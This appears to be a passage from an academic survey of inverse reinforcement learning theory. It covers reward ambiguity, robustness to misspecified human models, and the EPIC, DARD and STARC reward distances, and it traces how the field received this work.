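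The second row follows from the Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))). Behaviour therefore determines the differences between Q-values in the same state. Shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by that state's potential, so the differences stay the same, and redistribution does not change Q-values. The ambiguity is the same for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, although it plans differently. For that demonstrator, the row extends Cao and colleagues' first theorem to rewards that may depend on the next state.

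The last row is more surprising because it means that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues assume that the judge chooses between two fragments in the same way that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses between two actions, but using returns instead of Q-values.

Suppose β is 1 and the judge compares a single transition with doing nothing, which has a return of 0. The judge prefers the transition 73% of the time if it is worth 1, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so the error rate reveals the size of the reward. A perfect judge would prefer the transition every time in both cases, so its choices would show only that the reward is positive.

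Knowing only how outcomes rank may not be enough to choose the best action. Suppose a task ends after one action. The safe action always earns 4, and the risky one earns either 10 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better, with an average of 5. If it earned 6 instead of 10, its average would be 3 and the safe action would be better. A perfect judge would rank the outcomes the same way in both cases, so these comparisons cannot determine which action is better.

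The advantage of noise depends on the judge making errors in exactly the assumed way, and on seeing each comparison often enough to measure the error rate. Both conditions may fail in practice. Every result in the table also assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Skalse and colleagues leave finite data and misspecification to future work.

### When ambiguity matters

Not all ambiguity is harmful. Someone who wants only a good policy does not need to distinguish between two rewards with the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would generate and g(R) the thing one wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

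f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If the same condition holds when g is another data source, then f is at least as informative as g. Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself, so a method that learns only Q-values cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by redistribution, whatever its later steps.

If the environment stays the same, most of the data sources are enough to find an optimal policy, including numerical returns, noisy comparisons and all three types of demonstrator. The exception is a perfect judge's comparisons of fragments, which can be insufficient, as in the example with the risky action.

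Some sources are incomparable because each provides information that the other lacks. Shaping changes Q-values but redistribution does not, while redistribution changes the returns of trajectories but some kinds of shaping do not. Combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. But in a single environment most sources miss similar information, so Skalse and colleagues expect more from collecting data in several environments, which Cao and colleagues had proposed.

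### Why a learned reward can fail in a new environment

A reward that is good enough in one environment may be useless in another. Suppose pressing a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability, and the true reward is 4 for either door and 3 for not pressing. If redistribution cannot be detected from the data, an algorithm might learn rewards of 0 for the left door and 8 for the right. The mistake is harmless in this environment because pressing is still worth 4 on average.

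If the mechanism then changes so that the left door opens 75% of the time, pressing is still worth 4, but its expected value under the learned reward falls to 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the agent stops pressing. The error could be arbitrarily large, because for any number L, rewards of 2L − 4 for the left door and 12 − 2L for the right average 4 under the old odds and L under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, wherever the transition probabilities have changed, for any choice of expected values for the actions, some reward fits all the original data and produces those values.

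They note that this result relies on rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, because redistribution is impossible otherwise. Yet the ambiguity in Cao and colleagues' formula can cause the same kind of failure. An example uses the same two states as before, with potentials 0 and 10. In the first state, the agent can either wait or try to jump to the second, which works half the time. Each attempt has a true reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, so the agent should never try to jump.

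If rewards depend only on the state and the action, shaping adds its average effect, which for an attempted jump is half of 9, or 4.5. An algorithm might therefore learn a reward of 3.5 for jumping, together with the usual losses in the second state. These losses cancel the 4.5 exactly, so no demonstration in the original environment can reveal the mistake. But if jumps stop working, the agent never incurs the losses. It then keeps jumping forever, because each attempt earns 3.5 under the learned reward, although the true reward is -1.

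Potential shaping in its original form would not cause this problem, because the bonus would depend on the state the agent actually reached. The problem arises because the learned reward has the old environment's transition probabilities built into it. Restricting the form of the reward therefore does not always solve the problem, and observing behaviour in more than one environment, as Cao and colleagues propose, is safer.

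How bad the failure is depends on what else one knows. Suppose that the probability of the left door rises only from 50% to 51%, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 10. If the average reward from the doors was 4 before, it must now be between 3.92 and 4.08, so the agent will still press the button. The data would still fail a test based only on whether they determine an action's exact value.

### A quantitative response from Milan

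Lazzati and Metelli (2025), IRL theorists at the Politecnico di Milano with no apparent connection to Skalse's group, object to the ICML paper on this point in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They describe its approach as "more powerful and general" than the usual one of collecting feedback or adding assumptions until a single reward remains. But they find it hard to apply, because checking whether all the remaining rewards are equivalent is difficult except in simple cases. They also criticise it as merely qualitative, since a single non-equivalent reward fails the test, however small the difference.

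Their framework starts from the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback. The feedback can be almost any statement about the reward, such as "this policy is optimal" or "this trajectory is no better than that one", and each statement shrinks the set. The intended use has a loss L(r, x), which measures how much one would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward. Most existing algorithms pick some reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the x that minimises the largest possible loss,

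min over x of max over r of L(r, x),

where r ranges over the feasible set. They call the resulting value the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If it is small, the ambiguity does little harm, and if it is large, one should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with three actions and two possible rewards. The actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under the first reward, and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the second. The two rewards disagree about which action is best, so the feedback fails the test of Skalse and colleagues. But if Δ is 0.05, choosing the first action loses at most 0.05. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even mixture of the first two actions would be better, but it would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the second action about 5% of the time and loses at most 0.048. If they allow no loss, they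 recover the earlier condition, at least when each reward has a single best choice.

When the goal is to report a reward, the guess with the smallest worst-case error may be one that the feedback rules out. If the feedback leaves only 0 and 10 as possible values, a guess of 5 is certainly wrong, but it is off by only 5, whereas a guess of 0 or 10 could be off by 10.

No single algorithm can solve every such problem, so Lazzati and Metelli built one, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another in the eyes of the person whose reward is unknown. It works in three steps:

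1. It uses recorded behaviour to estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. If the feedback includes demonstrations, it also explores the demonstrator's environment to learn how it works.
2. It searches the feasible set for the reward that gives the first policy its largest advantage over the second, M, and the reward that gives it the smallest, m.
3. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the greatest possible error, (M − m)/2.

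A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so both problems are convex and the search is manageable. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computing steps needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem if some reward satisfies all the feedback constraints by a positive margin.

In an example of Rob-ReL's use, Alice attaches different values to passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road. Her true value for a policy that always steers right is 0.39 higher than for one that always steers left. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, Rob-ReL finds that this difference lies between −0.62 and 1.02. It reports the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64. It would also have hidden the fact that these six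 pieces of feedback do not establish which policy Alice prefers, which Rob-ReL makes clear because its range includes zero.

This is outside uptake at the third level, because IRL theorists adopted, criticised and generalised a safety-motivated framework. They kept its idea of judging ambiguity by its effect on the intended use. They had less need for its catalogue of undetectable changes, which made up most of the mathematics in the ICML paper, because Rob-ReL searches the feasible set directly.

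### Other reception in IRL theory

Most of the remaining evidence consists of citations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) cited the preprint within about six months of its release. Rolland, Viano and colleagues study how demonstrations from several experts can identify a reward and help it transfer to new environments, which is closer to the work of Cao and colleagues.

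Many IRL theorists were instead working on the feasible set, which Metelli and others had introduced in 2021, before the safety researchers' preprint. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) builds on the feasible set, and its introduction cites Skalse and colleagues in passing, among works that use additional human feedback to resolve ambiguity. For an optimal demonstrator, the feasible set and the first row of the table address nearly the same question. The main difference is that the feasible set also includes rewards under which actions the demonstrator never took were equally good, such as the reward of zero everywhere.

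*Reward Compatibility* addresses how much data an algorithm needs. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if a few known features determine the rewards and transitions. They therefore measure how well a reward fits, rather than only whether it fits, by the gap between the best possible return under that reward and the demonstrator's return. Suppose the best possible return is 100 under each of two rewards, and the demonstrator earns 95 under one and 60 under the other. Neither reward is in the feasible set, but the first is much more compatible with the demonstrations. The measure also works when the demonstrator is known to be suboptimal by an amount within some range. With this measure, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

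Both this paper and the one on robustness replace a sharp distinction with a matter of degree, but only the robustness paper does so in response to the safety researchers. The two papers share two authors, so the clearest evidence of interest in the safety researchers' work comes from one research group. That group is well placed to judge the work, since its members helped develop the closest rival to the safety researchers' theory.

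## Inference with a wrong model of the demonstrator

The results about ambiguity assume that the behavioural model is correct. No simple model of human behaviour is correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm cannot determine both the model and the reward from a single set of observations, even if it prefers simple explanations. For example, someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding.

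A wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. Some kinds made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier, but wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality worsened the inference by far more than the kinds differed from each other. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards and heads for it. An algorithm that assumes the person has seen both infers that the nearer reward can't be much worse than the farther one.

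A wrong model of the demonstrator may not matter to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a skill, because a false reward can still produce good imitation, but it matters when the aim is to find out what the person wants. With that aim, Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines exactly which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless.

### Harmless mistakes

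Let f be the behavioural model the algorithm assumes and g the rule the demonstrator really follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R*, the algorithm observes the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
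2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also equivalent, so the algorithm would succeed if its model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so the algorithm never sees behaviour its model rules out.
4. f and g are different.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, which the previous section describes.

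The main lemma is that, if the second condition holds, f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator may differ from the model only by behaving as the model predicts for an equivalent reward. Suppose the algorithm assumes β = 1 but the person's real β is 2. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee, the person chooses tea 88% of the time, and the algorithm infers a difference of 2. The inferred reward is twice the real one, but it gives the same preferences.

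The lemma gives these results for the three standard models:

| Assumed model | Demonstrators for whom the optimal policies come out right | Demonstrators for whom the ranking of all policies comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model exactly | None, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Those who differ from the model only in β |
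| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Those who differ from the model only in the entropy weight α |

The optimality model is fragile because it uses only the set of actions that the demonstrator takes. Its most informative version assumes that the demonstrator takes all the best actions and no others. If the demonstrator takes an action that isn't among the best, or omits one that is, the algorithm gets the set of best actions wrong.

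The Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification when the goal is only to find an optimal policy. Suppose tea is worth 3, coffee 2 and water 0, and a person picks tea 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. These choices aren't Boltzmann-rational for those values, but an algorithm that assumes they are will still infer that tea is best. It will get the full ranking wrong, though, because it will infer that coffee and water are equally good.

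### A wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount rate, except in environments where actions have no effect on the next state. None is robust to a mistake about the transition probabilities either. Any model under which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged is sensitive to the discount rate, because shaping that has no effect on behaviour at one rate changes it at another. Redistribution causes the same problem for the transition probabilities, as the example of the button and the two doors showed in the previous section.

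A traveller can go straight home, for a reward of 1, or stop at a shop on the way. The traveller discounts at 0.9, doesn't care about the shop and usually goes straight home. An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.95 might infer rewards of 1 for going straight home, 95 for entering the shop and −100 for leaving it. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, because at the assumed rate the detour is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. But a robot that pursues them at the traveller's real rate will go to the shop, because the detour is then worth 95 − 0.9 × 100 = 5. Even if the assumed rate were 0.901, rewards of 9,010 for entering and −10,000 for leaving would fit equally well, and would make the detour worth 10 at the real rate.

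A robot that also plans with the wrong rate of 0.95 would go straight home, because the two mistakes cancel. The theorem compares the true and learned rewards at a single rate, so it matters most to anyone who wants to reuse or interpret the learned reward. Making the comparison at 0.95 would not help, because the traveller's true reward might contain its own offsetting pair.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which wrong transition probabilities make two equivalent rewards into opposites. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so the two are indistinguishable. But if the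 algorithm assumes that the agent always moves as it intends, the first reward favours going right and the second punishes it.

The 2022 paper's definition treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so its results could not show how much a small mistake matters. Skalse and Abate supposed that if the assumed discount rate and transition probabilities were nearly right, the preferences implied by the learned reward would be similar to the true ones. To check this, they needed a way to measure the distance between reward functions.

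### EPIC and DARD

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how different they are. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes no preferences but produces a large difference, while two reward functions with tiny values can differ very little and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it performs, but the result depends on the training algorithm and the test environment.

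Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which needs no training. Their co-authors include Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, all known for work on AI safety. EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

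where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If R contains a shaping term, the random averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs, and everything cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones, and scaling a reward or adding a constant does not affect it.

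In experiments, EPIC gave a distance of zero between equivalent rewards for which two simpler measures gave nonzero distances. The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in unfamiliar environments.

The random draws can produce impossible transitions, such as a car jumping from one town to another. A learned reward function was not trained on such transitions, so the values it gives them may be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute identified this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses an approximate model of the environment to choose the transitions, which keeps the comparison close to situations the learned reward was trained on.

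### STARC and what a distance should guarantee

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set out a family of distances that take the environment's transition probabilities into account from the start. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Canonicalise: of all the rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
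2. Normalise: divide it by its length, the square root of that sum.
3. Measure: take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

If a drinks machine resets after every purchase, shaping can only add the same constant to every reward. Suppose tea is worth 5, coffee 3 and water 1. The canonical form of these rewards is (2, 0, −2). Rewards of 30, 20 and 10 have the canonical form (10, 0, −10), which is identical after normalising, so their distance from the original rewards is 0. Rewards of 1, 3 and 5 are at distance 1. Rewards of 5, 1 and 3, which keep tea as the best drink but swap the order of coffee and water, are at distance 0.5.

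The case for this measure rests on two regret bounds. Write J₁ and J₂ for expected return under rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose R₂ favours policy π₂ over π₁, or is indifferent between them. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant for the given environment. The left side is what someone whose true reward is R₁ loses by following R₂'s advice, and the bracket is the most they could possibly lose. In the last drinks example, someone who follows the learned reward may swap coffee for water, which costs 2 of a possible 4 per purchase.

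The second bound is a lower bound on the loss. For any two rewards, some such pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance, so a large distance always means that a large loss is possible. A measure is called sound if it satisfies the first bound and complete if it satisfies the second. Any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors. "Sound" and "complete" have different meanings when applied to graphical criteria.

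EPIC has neither property, because it does not account for how likely each outcome is. In the button example, suppose the left and right doors are equally likely and not pressing is worth 3.5. If the left door is worth 1,000 and the right door −992, pressing is worth 4 on average, so it is the better choice. Lowering the right door's reward to −994 reduces that average to 3, which makes not pressing better. The EPIC distance between these two reward functions is almost zero because they are almost perfectly correlated, even though the best action differs. Swapping the 1,000 and the −992 changes no policy's value, but under EPIC the result is nearly the opposite reward.

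Gleave and colleagues proved a correct regret bound for EPIC, but it grows with the size of the numbers in the reward function, not with the gap between the best and worst returns. In the button example, the bound is enormous even though those returns differ by only 0.5. *STARC* proves that no measure built like EPIC can be sound in the stronger sense. Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, is also an author of *STARC*. According to Skalse and Abate, DARD is neither sound nor complete.

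### How large the errors can be

In 2024, Skalse and Abate repeated their analysis using a distance between reward functions, replacing "equivalent" with "at most ε apart". The main lemma still holds. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are robust to a demonstrator who behaves as the model predicts for some reward at most ε from the true one, and errors in β and α remain harmless.

The guess that small mistakes about the discount rate or the environment would do little harm turned out to be wrong. However small the mistake, the models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. Half is the distance between any reward with preferences and one that is indifferent between all policies. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning roughly unrelated. Orthogonal rewards are actually 0.71 apart under their formula, so this overstates the result a little.)

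The number comes from a simple argument. Adding a huge offsetting pair to the traveller's reward, such as 9,000 for entering the shop and −10,000 for leaving, doesn't affect behaviour at a discount rate of 0.9, and neither does subtracting it. At any other rate the pair dominates everything else, so the two modified rewards are almost exact opposites, at a distance of nearly 1. No single learned reward can be within 0.5 of both. This matters in practice because estimates of people's discount rates vary fairly widely.

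A third result concerns the small errors that arise when an algorithm estimates a policy from a limited sample of behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, with such errors, no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, can guarantee an inference error below 1. Suppose a person with β = 1 values tea 0.002 more than coffee and therefore chooses tea 50.05% of the time. If the algorithm's estimate of that percentage is 0.1 percentage points too low, it infers the opposite preference.

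That mistake matters little, because the person hardly cares which drink they get, but under STARC it is the largest possible error, because normalising discards the strength of preferences. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because adding a large shaping term makes a reward function bigger without making anyone care more about its outcomes.

### A more optimistic analysis

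Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether better models of people reliably give better estimates of their rewards. They described the reward by a few parameters θ and measured the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. For the error in the human model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real and assumed policies, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another.

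Their first theorem is as pessimistic as any result in Skalse and Abate. It shows that when actions are continuous, for any data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to that model for whom the squared error between the true and inferred parameters exceeds half its largest possible value.

In Hong and colleagues' example, the action and θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher θ favours higher actions. The data consist of a single action at 1, so the algorithm infers a θ near 1. The real θ is near 0, but people with such a θ are oddly drawn to a tiny interval around the observed action. The interval is so narrow that their real policy is almost identical overall to the one the algorithm assumes. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded data.

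Their second theorem gives the hopeful result. On average over possible data sets,

E[squared error in θ] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence],

where the divergence is averaged over the states the person really visits. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the bound on the error in the reward. The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the data determine θ uniquely, which sets aside the whole problem of partial identifiability. The other, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability, drawn as a curve against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount c.

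Roughly, the second assumption means that once an action becomes less appealing as θ rises, raising θ further cannot make it more appealing again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. Taken literally, the assumption also fails in any state where behaviour doesn't depend on the reward, such as an inescapable trap. A version that holds on average would probably be enough, though. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds.

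Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate or in the person's beliefs about the environment, but the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500. In their grid experiments θ lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error cannot exceed 9 even without the bound. For errors of this kind, the experiments are more informative than the bound.

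### Experiments with simulated and real people

The first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The agent could head for a distant goal worth θ, which the algorithm had to infer, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava traps lay in between, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. In every grid, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred θ, and the error in θ grew less than proportionally to the error in the model.

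The pattern held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. θ was the pad's position, and the simulated players misjudged the strength of their engines or were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into a model of a near-optimal player, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. Some improvement was inevitable, because the final model was the same policy that had produced the data. The more useful finding is that small errors remaining in the model never caused a disastrous estimate.

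### Why both conclusions can hold

Skalse and Abate and Hong and colleagues look for different guarantees. Skalse and Abate want one that covers every possible reward function, so a single bad case defeats it. Their bad cases rely on huge rewards that almost cancel, such as 9,010 for entering a shop and −10,000 for leaving it. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by limiting the size of rewards and leaving one number unknown in each experiment.

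They also measure different things. If no reward in the traveller's problem can exceed 1 in size, assuming a discount rate of 0.901 instead of 0.9 changes the value of the detour by at most 0.001. That error is tiny in units of reward, but it could reverse the preference of someone who was almost indifferent, and STARC would count the reversal in full.

An analyst can therefore expect a better model of the human to improve the inferred reward when the reward's form is already known and only a few numbers are missing, but has no such assurance when any reward function is allowed. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to get around their results, but the set must contain the true reward, and nobody knows how to ensure that for human values in general. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound how badly a robot will perform in an unknown environment, since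 some environments magnify small errors in the reward.

### Reception of the distances and the misspecification theorems

The 2022 paper did unusually well at the first level of acceptance, publication. It won the top paper award at the 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which accepted 1,721 of 8,777 submissions (St Hugh's College, *St Hugh's Fellow's paper receives Outstanding Paper Award at flagship AI conference*, 2023). AAAI's own list names it as the only winner of that year's Outstanding Paper Award, ahead of twelve "distinguished" papers. The award is strong evidence that a committee covering all of AI admired the work, but it does not show that IRL researchers use it.

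EPIC, DARD, *STARC* and the 2024 sensitivity paper all appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, the last as a poster. In November 2024, Skalse and Abate combined their results in a preprint, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the train example in the first section. Its theorems draw on work already published at general AI and machine-learning conferences, so the preprint does more to make the theory accessible than to show that the theory has been accepted.

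The reward distances have been adopted more widely than the theorems. In 2024 Skalse and Abate described EPIC as the most widely used measure of its kind, judging by citations. Researchers at a car company's laboratory found a fault in EPIC that affected learned rewards and built DARD to replace it, which is a clear case of outside uptake. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) presents EPIC as an established method and introduces a distance for data that cover only a small share of the possible transitions. It keeps EPIC's basic plan of removing shaping before comparing rewards.

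*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC to choose which of a robot's learned skills to apply to a new task. Each skill has its own reward function, and the robot picks the one whose reward is closest to the task's. The paper says that others had typically used EPIC for benchmarking and for evaluating learned rewards, and that it was the first, to its authors' knowledge, to optimise the distance itself. It is about ordinary robot learning, but one of its authors, Pieter Abbeel, had co-written the CIRL paper with Russell, so it is less independent than DARD.

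EPIC's success is therefore mostly at the third level, as a tool. Its inventors released the software themselves, with a tutorial, through Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the code is weak evidence for the fourth level. EPIC has remained popular despite the fault identified in *STARC*. It can predict how trained policies perform, which may matter more than a worst-case guarantee to a researcher who wants a quick check on a learned reward.

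The misspecification theorems have had narrower uptake. Skalse and Abate wrote the main extensions themselves, first to distances in 2024 and then to the combined theory. They explained the work to AI researchers in general in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), and Skalse summarised it for safety researchers on the Alignment Forum. The work of Hong and colleagues does not count as uptake, because the two groups worked in parallel and released their first papers in the same month, December 2022. Hong and colleagues also have ties to AI safety. They present reward inference as central to aligning AI with what people want, Dragan is another of the CIRL authors, and Bhatia had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks from AI.

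IRL researchers were also already working on parts of the problem. In 2021, Viano and colleagues published an algorithm for learning from a demonstrator whose environment differs from the learner's. The theorem that no standard model tolerates such a difference came a year later. It shows why such algorithms are needed, and Skalse and Abate cite this one as an example of what the field should build.
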